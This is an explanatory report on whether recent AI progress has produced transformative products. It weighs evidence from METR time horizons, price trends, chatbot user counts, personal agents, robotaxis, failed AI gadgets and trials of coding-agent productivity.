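# Has AI progress produced a wave of transformative products? Telling new value from replacement of existing software

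## What would count as a transformative AI product?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, speech or computer code on request. It reached the general public in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chat assistant that runs on a large language model (a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to predict which words come next). Google, Anthropic, Meta and several Chinese companies now offer competing models, and many other firms build products on them. The models have improved very quickly, but people disagree about whether useful new products have followed or whether AI mostly does what search engines and office software already did, only a little faster.

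Some of the doubters know the industry well. The journalist John Battelle (2026) and the publisher Tim O'Reilly (2026), who have both followed computing for decades, raise the question in the titles of *Where's All the AI Magic?* and *Where Are the "Killer Apps" of AI?* A killer app is a product so useful that people adopt the underlying technology to get it. Moore (2026), in *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps*, found only 11 products new to the ranking, the fewest in seven editions. Moore works for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and has no obvious reason to play down the market.

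### How fast the models are improving

One widely used yardstick comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed it there under the name "time horizon": the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. To find it, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks against the clock, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model on the same tasks, several times each, and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the time a task takes a person and *h* is the model's horizon, the curve has the form

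chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly one half.

The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents usually finish several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task as long as its horizon. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

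In March 2025 the longest AI time horizon was about an hour. METR's earlier chart showed it doubling every four months, or growing eightfold each year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November 2026 METR added tasks that take people far longer, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

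The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their level. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported in March 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval was 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR then had few very long tasks. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that the tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for models than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. That casts some doubt on the early part of the trend, but all the growth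 since March 2025 has been above the easier range.

The second yardstick is price. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) worked out the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks (standard tests) covering mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question. Across the benchmarks, the price of a fixed level of performance fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a level (66% a quarter) and about half as fast two years later.

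Buyers do not get all of that decline. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) tracked posted prices for 3,208 models and found that the price of any one model fell by only about 10% a year. Adjusted for quality, prices roughly halved. The price per completed task stopped falling, because newer "reasoning" models write out long workings before they answer, and the customer pays for every word. Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score, so a firm probably gets their 13-fold decline only if it keeps switching models.

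Both yardsticks also lean towards work that a computer can mark. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reported a clear speed-up on three of four measures, and noted that those three draw mostly on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. METR's November tests included some tasks that call for judgment. In one, according to Newsroom America, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful.

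Ordinary work is even messier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks that AI completes inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The ratios are rough because Naam estimated the benchmark-based horizons from another index of model ability. But METR would expect a gap in this direction, because its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs depend on background knowledge and on other people. AI agents also perform substantially worse when evaluators judge the work as a whole.

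### From a better model to a changed activity

Progress in the laboratory reaches people's lives in four stages. Capability is what a model can do in tests, whether or not anyone uses it for that. A product is something that runs on a model and that people can use for a purpose. Adoption is people using the product. Effect is the resulting change in their work, spending or time.

A small experiment by Battelle shows that progress can stop at any of these points. Battelle asked a Google Home speaker how the San Francisco Giants baseball team was doing, and it answered with one sentence giving the team's place in its division. A Google search on a computer added a box with the standings. Only AI Mode, the conversational version of Google search, offered a full summary of the team's poor season. Google clearly had the capability but had not put it into the speaker. The product existed on the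 phone, but Battelle was not in the habit of using it. Even daily use would have had little effect, since a newspaper's sports page gives the same information. This is only one person asking one question, but a more capable model would not have removed any of the three obstacles.

### Three kinds of product

A *novel application* does something that no earlier product did at a price most users could afford. Suppose the treasurer of a village choir, who can't program, asks an AI to build an app that tracks subscriptions and sheet music, and has it working by the evening. (People call this vibe coding, which means making software by describing it, without reading or writing most of the code.) A freelance programmer could have built the same app ten years ago, but the choir couldn't have afforded it.

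A *cheaper substitute* does roughly what an existing product does, for less money or effort. For example, a newsletter writer might use an image generator instead of a stock-photo library. An *AI feature* is an AI function that a company adds to software people already use, such as a button in an email program that summarises a long thread.

Many products fit more than one category, because the category depends on the user as much as on the software, so it is safer to classify each use than the product as a whole. A company that used to pay a translator can use a chat assistant as a cheaper substitute to translate a letter from the tax office. The same assistant gives a newly arrived family, who would otherwise have guessed at the letter's meaning, a translation they could never afford before. AI Mode is an AI feature of a search engine, and it is also a substitute for opening five links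 and reading them. A product's category can also change as prices fall. A service that only large firms could buy last year may be affordable for a household next year, and it then becomes a novel application for that household even though the software hasn't changed.

### Four tests of "transformative"

People apply the word "transformative" to almost anything that sells well. A stricter use of it would ask for four things:

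- Many people use the product. For a professional tool, "many" means a large share of those who do that kind of work, so software for radiologists can pass with a few tens of thousands of users.
- They keep using it. Analysts call this retention, the share of a group of new users who are still active after a given time.
- It does something that was previously impossible, or that most of its users could not afford.
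- It changes how people organise an activity: who does it, in what order, or with whose help.

None of these tests is enough alone. A software company can switch on an AI feature for all its customers and report an enormous number of users, none of whom chose it. A demonstration may do something no product did before but hold people's attention for only a week. The last test is the hardest to meet, and evidence for it takes the longest to appear, but it best distinguishes a transformative product from a merely popular one.

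The spreadsheet is a useful test case for these criteria. Dan Bricklin wrote the first version of VisiCalc in 1979, and Bob Frankston rewrote it to run efficiently on the Apple II, an early home computer. O'Reilly recalls people rushing out to buy computers so that they could use it, and calls it the first killer app. It still had a small audience by modern standards, because few people owned a computer. An observer in 1980 who looked only at the number of users would probably have concluded that it wasn't transformative.

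Retention can be measured for a brand or for a whole category of product. VisiCalc lost its market within a few years to Lotus 1-2-3, which later lost its own to Microsoft Excel, but people who had taken up spreadsheets kept using them. An investor in VisiCalc would care about the brand, but the category matters more for judging whether personal computers produced transformative products. The same will hold for AI products that overtake one another every few months.

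Despite its reputation, VisiCalc may not have done anything previously impossible, since large companies could already run financial models on mainframes. Small-business owners could not, so VisiCalc passes the affordability test. It passes the last test most convincingly. On paper, changing one assumption in a budget meant recalculating every dependent figure by hand. With a spreadsheet, a manager could change one cell, have the rest update automatically, and try a dozen versions in a morning without sending anything to the finance department. Many more people began to do their own planning. This was not the change in organisation that people had forecast. O'Reilly remembers a general expectation that spreadsheets would put all accountants out of work, but the profession survived and most accountants now use spreadsheets.

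### What a product is worth

A product can fail these tests and still be worth a great deal. If a cheaper substitute saves a hundred million people five dollars each, nobody's life changes much, but the total savings are half a billion dollars. Judging AI products therefore requires measuring their value as well as testing whether they are transformative, and two ideas from economics can help.

Consumer surplus is the most that buyers would have paid for a product, minus what they did pay. Someone who would pay up to $50 a month for a chat assistant, and gets it for $20, has a surplus of $30 a month. If the assistant is free, the surplus is the whole $50, and none of it appears in any company's sales. Revenue can therefore be a poor guide to how much a product benefits its users, and some economists use surveys to ask people what the product is worth to them.

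The counterfactual is what users would have done had the product not existed. It matters because they would usually have used something else. If the same person could fall back on a free search engine that met most of their needs, the assistant would be worth far less than $50 to them. The choir treasurer's only fallback was a paper ledger. Two products with the same number of users and the same revenue can have very different counterfactuals, and much of the argument about AI depends on unstated guesses about them.

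People give four main answers, and some hold more than one. One is that there has been no wave yet. On this view, the models are remarkable, but most people use them to do a better version of what they did before. O'Reilly takes this possibility seriously, comparing today's chat assistants to the web browsers of the 1990s, which came before the services that made the web indispensable.

Others think general assistants and coding agents already amount to a wave of transformative products. Coding agents are AI systems that write, edit and run code over many steps with little supervision. In their view, doubters are looking for hundreds of new products and overlooking how many different things these two kinds can do.

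A third group holds that the value is large but mostly not reflected in prices. Users pay nothing, or far less than the product is worth to them, so the gain is missing from the sales figures and productivity statistics where sceptics look for it.

The remaining answer is that transformative AI products are arriving about as fast as those built on earlier technologies did. Factory owners took decades to reorganize their plants around the electric motor. If AI follows a similar pace, four years after ChatGPT is too early to expect more than the first few transformative products.

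## Which AI products do consumers use, and how deeply?

The general chat assistant is the only AI product that is clearly in wide use. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in late September 2026, up from just over 900 million in February. According to CTV News, the company had expected to pass a billion earlier in the year but faced more competition.

*ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* (The News in Data, 2026) compares the growth of AI assistants with that of older social apps. ChatGPT took about 44 months to reach a billion users, compared with 49 for TikTok and 103 for Facebook. Meta AI and Google's Gemini reached a billion sooner, but both are built into products that billions of people already had, such as WhatsApp and Android phones.

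| Assistant | Users | Period | Date | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion | week | September 2026 | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT | 1.1 billion | month | May 2026 | Sensor Tower |
| Gemini | 1 billion | month | about August 2026 | Google |
| Gemini | 900 million | month | May 2026 | Google |
| Gemini | 662 million | month | May 2026 | Sensor Tower |
| Meta AI | 1 billion | month | May 2025 | Meta |
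| Claude | 245 million | month | May 2026 | Sensor Tower |
| Grok | 117 million | month | March 2026 | SpaceX |

These numbers can't be compared directly, because a monthly count is always at least as large as a weekly count of the same users. Suppose 100 people use an assistant in a four-week month, 40 of them every week and 60 in only one week. An average of 15 occasional users use it each week, so the assistant has 100 monthly users but 55 weekly ones. A billion monthly users for Gemini could therefore mean a far smaller audience than a billion weekly users for ChatGPT.

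A "user" is also not always one person. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) points to a footnote in OpenAI's 2025 research. The company counted accounts and, for visitors who had not logged in, browser cookies, the small files that let a website recognise a returning browser. Someone who opened ChatGPT on a phone and an office computer without logging in would count twice. Nobody outside OpenAI has a reliable estimate of how many separate people the 1.2 billion represents. OpenAI first spoke of its "collective" weekly users, which left it unclear which products the number covered, but in November its head of consumer products applied the figure to ChatGPT alone, according to Sacra.

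An outside firm estimates the use of every app by the same method, so its figures are better than the companies' own for comparing rivals. The two can still differ widely. For May 2026, the estimate for Gemini from Sensor Tower, one such firm, was about a quarter below Google's own count.

Surveys can estimate how many people use a product, but the results depend on what people remember and how the question defines use. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February. Some 49% said they used chatbots, the most successful AI product. About half of these users, or 24% of all adults, said they used them daily. In 2024, 33% of adults said they used chatbots, although Pew worded the question differently then.

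The Pew survey also shows that adding the companies' user counts together would count many people more than once. The shares of adults using each of seven named chatbots, from ChatGPT at 44% to Character.ai at 3%, sum to 116%, but only 49% of adults use any chatbot, so each user uses more than two on average.

AI summaries at the top of search results reach more Americans than chatbots do. Six in ten adults told Pew that they read them. But the summaries are a feature that appears without users asking for it, so their reach is weak evidence of demand.

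### Who pays, and for what

Moore's ranking for Andreessen Horowitz gives a view of the whole market. It lists the 50 websites with the most monthly visits, as estimated by the analytics firm Similarweb, and the 50 mobile apps with the most monthly users, according to Sensor Tower. Products qualify only if generative AI is central to them. The seventh edition, from October 2026, has only 11 newcomers. In August 2025, Moore and a co-author counted 11 on the web list and another 14 on the mobile list.

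There are decent reasons not to read too much into that fall. A list with 100 places measures turnover, which drops in any market once the leaders are established. It can't show whether the number of useful products is growing. The rules have also changed. From the sixth edition, as The Decoder noted, the ranking admitted established products that had made AI central, such as the design tool Canva and the video editor CapCut, and these now hold places that a start-up might have taken. The seventh edition dropped products made mainly for sexual content, which removed some possible newcomers but also freed places for others. Neither list covers desktop programs or agents that work inside messaging apps, which include some of the newest products.

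To catch those, Moore added a ranking by spending, using data on US consumers' card payments from the firm YipitData. In August 2026, 4.5% of US consumers were paying for a personal subscription to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. Given Pew's 49%, roughly one user in eleven pays. The worldwide ratio looks similar. In December OpenAI announced more than 100 million paying subscribers, or about one in twelve weekly users, but that total includes business subscriptions (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). The 50 million reported in February did not, so the number of paying consumers may not have doubled.

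Spending is also very uneven. The top tenth of spenders account for about half of it, so on average they spend about nine times as much as the rest. They mostly buy tools for coding, productivity and creative work. Some are probably freelancers paying for work tools with a personal card, which would make part of this "consumer" market professional.

Moore sums up consumer use as wide but not very deep. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, so its description of heavy users as highly profitable deserves some suspicion. The low share of paying users is a poor guide to how much people value the product, since most people have never paid for a search engine or a social network either. Those services made money from advertising, while nearly all AI revenue so far has come from subscriptions and usage charges. That has begun to change. By October, more than 100,000 advertisers had used ChatGPT's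 advertising platform, according to Radar Digital. Surveys that ask how much people would have to be paid to give up an assistant measure its value better than card data do.

The spending data show real competition among the assistants. In January 2026 ChatGPT had eight times as many paying US subscribers as Claude and four times as many as Gemini, according to Andreessen Horowitz. By August it had about three times as many as either. Consumers are switching between assistants or paying for more than one, and this has happened much faster than new kinds of product have appeared.

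### What people use assistants for

The most detailed evidence comes from OpenAI. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, used software to sort about 1.1 million messages from consumer accounts by topic, so that no person had to read them. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of messages, while programming made up only about 4%. For writing, people more often asked ChatGPT to edit, criticise or translate their own text than to write something from scratch. The share of messages related to work shrank over time, and by June 2025 about 73% were unrelated to work.

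More recent figures show the same pattern. In Pew's 2026 survey, 42% of adults used chatbots to search for information, making it the most common use. OpenAI reported the same year that use of ChatGPT for search had nearly tripled in a year. Pew also found that 38% of employed adults used chatbots for tasks at work. A fifth of all adults had asked chatbots for medical advice, and a fifth had asked for information on diet and fitness.

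Pew's figures are shares of adults and OpenAI's are shares of messages, which explains some apparent contradictions. Pew found that 24% of adults used chatbots to make or edit images or videos, while image creation was about 4% of the messages in OpenAI's sample. Many people make pictures occasionally but ask questions much more often.

Some of these uses replace existing tools or help from other people. Looking up a fact replaces a web search, and asking for an email to be tidied up replaces a spellchecker or a colleague. Tutoring is a better candidate for a new use. About a tenth of ChatGPT messages asked for teaching or tutoring, and most of the people who sent them probably could not have afforded a private tutor who was available late at night. Medical questions are harder to classify because the chatbot is a substitute of uncertain quality for people who would otherwise have phoned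 a doctor, but something new for those who would have worried and done nothing.

The surveys offer only hints about whether assistants change how people organise their lives. Pew found that 30% of adults, or about three in five chatbot users, thought chatbots helped their productivity, but only 8% thought they helped their happiness. Slightly more people reported harm than help to their relationships. This is roughly what one would expect from a good tool that people fit into their existing routines.

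### Pictures, music, companions and translation

Image generators caught the public's attention in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and Midjourney was one of the best known. By January 2026 Midjourney had fallen to 43rd on Andreessen Horowitz's web list, while Canva, which includes image generation among many other design tools, stood third. People now make pictures in assistants and editing software, so image generation has largely gone from a separate product to a feature of others. It passes the test of reach, and it lets people who can't draw produce illustrations they would never have commissioned. Its effect on how people do creative work looks smaller. *Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps* (AlMulla, Assi and Hassan, 2025) cites a survey by Tang and colleagues in which people used image tools mostly for early ideas and seldom for finished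 work.

Music generators have made songs easy to produce, but the songs have not attracted much of an audience. The streaming service Deezer reported in November 2025 that it was receiving about 50,000 wholly AI-generated tracks a day, around a third of all new uploads. It estimated that year that such tracks drew only about 0.5% of streams, and that most of those streams were fraudulent, meaning bots played the tracks to collect royalties. These figures cover only one service and leave out songs that are never uploaded, such as one made for a friend's birthday. Music generators may be new and worth having for people who make such songs, but they have not changed what most people listen to.

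Companion apps, which offer conversation with an invented character, have the opposite profile, with few but strongly attached users. Only 4% of US adults told Pew that they used chatbots for companionship, although 10% had turned to them for emotional support. AlMulla and colleagues analysed about a million reviews of 171 generative AI apps on Google's app store and found emotional connection among the ten most common topics. Over time, those reviews moved from delight at the novelty to worries about dependency and addiction. People who write reviews are not typical users, so the study doesn't show how common the problem is. But it does show a weakness in using retention to judge a product's value, because users who can't stop are still active after a year even though the product may be doing them no good.

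AI companions count as new because people could not previously buy a friend who was available at all hours. There is also some evidence that more carefully designed products help their users. In a trial by Heinz and colleagues, which AlMulla and colleagues cite, a mental health chatbot significantly reduced users' symptoms.

Translation is useful to far more people but is much less new. Google Translate dates from 2006, and for a tourist reading a French menu, today's models improve on something that already worked. The gain is larger for languages that earlier software did not cover. In June 2024 Google used a language model to add 110 languages, giving many of their speakers their first automatic translation from Google. People also use AI assistants to translate, and translation made up between 4% and 5% of the messages that Chatterji and colleagues studied.

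### Personal agents

The most plausible successor to the chat assistant is the personal agent, a program that acts for its user by sending emails, making bookings or buying things, often without waiting for a request. Meta launched its agent, Muse, on September 8, 2026, and OpenAI introduced Dots three weeks later. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an agent that notices a jump in an internet bill and looks for a better deal, or sees that a recently bought television is now $300 cheaper and prepares a refund request for the owner to approve. These are OpenAI's examples of what the product is for, not evidence of how people use it.

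If agents work as described, there is a good case for calling them a novel application. Rich people have long employed assistants to chase refunds and rearrange appointments, but few others could afford to. Agents would also change who does the household's paperwork, which is the kind of reorganisation that the hardest of the four tests requires.

Muse's weekly use is still small compared with ChatGPT's. According to The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* (2026), just over 3 million people a week were giving Muse at least one instruction a few weeks after its launch, about one for every 400 weekly users of ChatGPT. Its downloads look much better, at an estimated 10.2 million in the United States within 40 days, a pace that only 11 other apps had matched. But EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) also gives Sensor Tower's estimate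 that Meta was putting 39% of its advertising spending behind Muse in October, and heavy advertising tends to bring in people who are merely curious. Seven days after installing Muse, 30% of US users were still active, but it is unknown whether they will still use it in a year.

Cost has also held agents back. Battelle argued in June 2026 that AI remained a chatbot on a phone or in a browser because answers were so expensive to produce, and that this would not change until costs fell by several orders of magnitude. Dots is a partial test of that view. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that OpenAI first restricted it to a $100-a-month plan, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the computing it required as one reason. On December 2 the company extended it to the $20 plan. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) explains that OpenAI had begun sending tasks to cheaper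 models, and that one new model cost about a seventh as much as the company's earlier top model on demanding everyday tasks, by OpenAI's own measure.

Battelle was right that cost was the obstacle but probably overestimated how far costs had to fall. A sevenfold drop was enough to cut the price by four-fifths in about two months, but not to make Dots free, and most ChatGPT users pay nothing.

### Robotaxis

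Driverless taxis are the clearest example of an AI product that acts in the physical world. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. In February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week across six US metropolitan areas, but most people in the world have never been in a city where they could take one.

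For passengers, a robotaxi is a substitute for a taxi, and it isn't always cheaper. In spring 2025 the price-comparison firm Obi found that an average Waymo ride in San Francisco cost about $20, compared with about $16 for Uber and $14 for Lyft. People who pay more for the same journey must value something about the robotaxi, perhaps the privacy or the style of driving.

The larger benefit may go to people outside the car. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians than human drivers in the same cities. The researchers work for Waymo, but they published in a peer-reviewed journal, and US companies have to report such crashes to the government. Revenue and user counts don't include the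 benefit to pedestrians, who aren't customers.

Robotaxis already replace the human driver, and they could pass all four tests if they become widespread. But they are weak evidence about the recent improvement in language models, because Waymo was carrying passengers without drivers before that improvement began.

### Launches that failed

Several companies bet that AI would need its own device. The Humane AI Pin, a $699 badge that answered spoken questions and projected text onto the wearer's palm, went on sale in April 2024 and required a $24 monthly subscription. Reviewers found it slow, hot and often wrong. By August, The Verge reported, customers were returning more pins than they were buying. In February 2025 HP agreed to buy most of Humane's assets for $116 million, and at the end of that month Humane shut down the pin's online services, which disabled nearly all of its functions.

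The Rabbit R1, a $199 handheld assistant, came out in the same month as the pin. About 100,000 people bought one, but five months later its founder, Jesse Lyu, said that about 5,000 were using it on any given day. By then, journalists had run its software on an ordinary Android phone, so it was unclear why anyone needed to carry a second device.

Both products failed because their buyers already owned a phone that did the same things faster, not because nobody wanted an AI assistant. A better model would have fixed the wrong answers, but the gadgets would still have added little to what a phone could do.

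Some software products have failed too. In September 2023 Meta introduced chat characters with the faces of celebrities, and it withdrew them in less than a year. The celebrities gave people a reason to try the characters once but little reason to return.

The outlook for home speakers is less settled. About 35% of US adults have one, and they wouldn't need to buy a new device. In 2025, Amazon and Google both began to offer versions of their speakers' assistants that run on language models, with the fuller versions tied to paid memberships. This went against Battelle's prediction that Google would never put its best models into speakers, because speakers offer no good place for advertising and few owners would pay for another subscription. Battelle's own speaker still gave a one-line answer in June 2026, so the new assistants had not reached everyone.

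### One product or many?

A sceptic can fairly say that four years of progress have produced one big consumer product. The most visited AI site in 2023 is still the most visited in 2026, and its most popular use is looking things up, which people could already do. Image generation has gone from a separate business to a feature of other products, the AI gadgets are gone, companions have a small following, and agents are only a few months old.

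The reply is that counting apps is the wrong measure, because people can now use a single assistant for image generation, translation, tutoring and some emotional support. If each had arrived as a separate app with a hundred million users, people would call them a wave. When a general product keeps absorbing uses that might have become new apps, few newcomers enter the ranking, so the 11 debuts are consistent with assistants doing well.

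They are also what one would expect if people had run out of good ideas, so the ranking can't settle the matter. How people use the products is better evidence, and it supports a middle position. Assistants have the reach of a transformative product, and they give some people help they couldn't get before. But half of American adults don't use them, many who do are replacing a search, and there is little sign yet that consumers organise their days differently because of them. The people who spend most on AI are buying tools to code and get work done, and any deeper change is more likely to appear in their jobs than at home.

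## Which AI products have changed professional work?

About half of American employees have used AI at work, but only a minority use it regularly. In August 2026, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, 16% used it daily, 32% at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year. Daily use was highest in technology, at 44%, followed by finance at 29% and professional services at 24%. In the other seven industries that Gallup tracks, it ranged from 8% to 17%.

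People mostly use AI at work for the same things as at home. Kemp, in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, reports Gallup's finding that in the second quarter of 2026, 51% of employees who used AI used it for writing and editing, and 49% for search or research. Only 16% used it for help with coding, or about 8% of all employees. But they were among the most satisfied, with 77% saying AI had improved their productivity, compared with 65% of those who used it for search.

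The time savings are just as uneven. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 20,000 American workers that summer. A third said AI saved them at least an hour a week, but 8% of workers accounted for half of the hours saved. In information technology, 74% of workers reported saving an hour or more, compared with 26% in health care and social assistance. These are workers' own estimates, and the survey did not use a random sample, so the uneven pattern is more reliable than the totals.

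Few employees think AI has changed how their workplace runs. In May 2026, Gallup surveyed people whose employers had introduced AI. About two-thirds said it had helped their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done. The 14% excludes people who merely agreed, but Kemp (2026) reported the same pattern in November in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*. Frequent users spent less time searching and writing, while most saw no change in collaboration or mental effort.

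A national average can hide a profession that has changed a great deal, and software development is the obvious place to look for one.

### How coding agents work, and who uses them

The first popular AI coding tools, such as GitHub Copilot in 2021, suggested the next few lines while a programmer typed. A coding agent takes on a whole task. If a developer tells it that the export button in an accounting program produces an empty file, the agent finds and reads the code behind the button, works out a likely cause and edits the code. It then runs the program's tests and, if any fail, reads the error messages and tries again. When the tests pass, it reports what it changed, and the developer accepts the work or asks for something different.

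The most detailed account of this work comes from Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code. Its paper *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. To protect privacy, an AI model read the transcripts and sorted them into categories. In a typical session, the user gave about four instructions, and Claude responded to each with around ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command.

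People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Programmers now spend less time writing code and more time specifying what it should do and checking the result.

Just over half of the sessions were for writing, fixing or testing code. The rest were for running software, exploring how a system worked, planning changes, analysing data and writing documents. Over seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while data analysis and document writing together rose from about 10% to 20%. The share spent on fixes may have fallen because better models left fewer bugs, or because people found more uses for the agent.

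Programmers are the largest group of users, followed by people in business and finance, design and media, management, and science. Anthropic found that these other groups succeeded almost as often as programmers. In sessions that produced code, software professionals reached "verified success" 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. A session counted as a verified success only if the model reading the transcript judged that users got what they wanted and found firm evidence of it, such as a passed test or the user's explicit confirmation. On a looser measure that includes partial success, the rates were 89% and 88%.

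Knowing the subject mattered more than knowing how to program. The researchers rated each user's expertise in the specific task, so an accountant who had never written code could count as an expert if they knew exactly which rules a bookkeeping script had to enforce. Novices' sessions reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. The comparison adjusted for task type, estimated task value and month.

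The comparison between occupations is weaker evidence, because people choose their own tasks. A lawyer who writes a script to find missing clauses in a folder of contracts may be attempting something much easier than an engineer rebuilding a payment system. The study also can't show whether anyone used the software afterwards. Still, the lawyer's script, like the choir treasurer's app, might never have existed without AI. A coding agent is a novel application for users like these, whereas it gives professional programmers a new way to do familiar work.

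### What the revenue shows

Companies are paying heavily for these tools. According to Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Claude Code launched publicly in mid-2025 and reached $1 billion in annualized revenue within six months. (Annualized revenue is what a company would earn in a year if it kept selling at its current rate.)

Anthropic's total revenue has grown even faster. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, reports that it was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. The figures come from the company's S-1, the document a US firm files before it sells shares to the public. Third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, this was 47% more than in the second quarter, when revenue grew about 144%.

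Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that the same filing shows a loss of $80.7 billion. Rijo attributes $72.4 billion of the loss to non-cash accounting charges, so the loss does not mean that Anthropic spends $6 to earn each dollar. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains that the rising value of Anthropic's shares forced it to revalue notes it had issued to investors.

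Spending outside programming looks much lower. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports that employers pay less than $75 a month on average for each user of Anthropic's enterprise plan who doesn't code. The article also reports that 11,900 customers spent more than $100,000. Their spending probably comes mainly from coding and from firms that build their own products on Anthropic's models.

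Revenue from coding agents is good evidence that employers want them. It is better evidence than the number of users, because companies are unlikely to keep paying for tools they don't want. Revenue is weaker evidence of what the agents achieve, since a company may pay because its rivals do or because its engineers would complain if it stopped. Finding out whether the agents save time requires an experiment.

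### Do coding agents make developers faster?

The best-known experiment found that AI slowed developers down. METR ran it between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on open-source projects they knew well. They listed 246 tasks, and METR randomly chose which they could use AI for. According to Fortune, most used the code editor Cursor Pro or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with it.

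That result is now dated because it describes early-2025 tools, and it covers only developers who already knew their code well. It remains useful mainly as a warning about self-reports, because the developers still believed afterwards that AI had made them faster. METR has since measured the effect in several other ways.

| Period | Participants | Method | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 experienced developers | Trial, tasks assigned at random | 19% more time (2% to 39% more) |
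| From August 2025 | 10 of the same developers | Trial, tasks assigned at random | 18% less time (38% less to 9% more) |
| From August 2025 | 47 other developers | Trial, tasks assigned at random | 4% less time (15% less to 9% more) |
| January 2026 | 7 METR staff | Estimates from session transcripts | 1.5 to 13 times faster on tasks done with an agent |
| February to April 2026 | 349 technical workers | Survey | 3 times faster, with 1.4 to 2 times the value (medians) |

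The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so on their own they don't establish that AI saved any time. METR (2026) also considers the estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. One compared going back to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to an Uber. Some developers declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did take part withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

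Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the others, so it cuts the total from 20 hours to 15, a saving of 25%. If the developer keeps the five tasks that AI speeds up out of the study, the researchers will measure no saving. For this reason, METR thinks its estimates probably understate the true effect.

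Developers turned down $50 an hour to work on projects of their own choosing because they would have had to do half the work without AI. The lower pay explains some of this reluctance, since the first trial had paid $150 an hour. But their willingness to give up income to keep using AI very clearly meets the test of retention.

The METR (2026) survey has the opposite bias. It asked people separately about speed and value, because AI can tempt them into work that is quick but not very useful. A researcher might spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would have taken a week by hand, but the project may hardly have needed one. The median respondent reported tripling their speed but at most doubling the value of their work.

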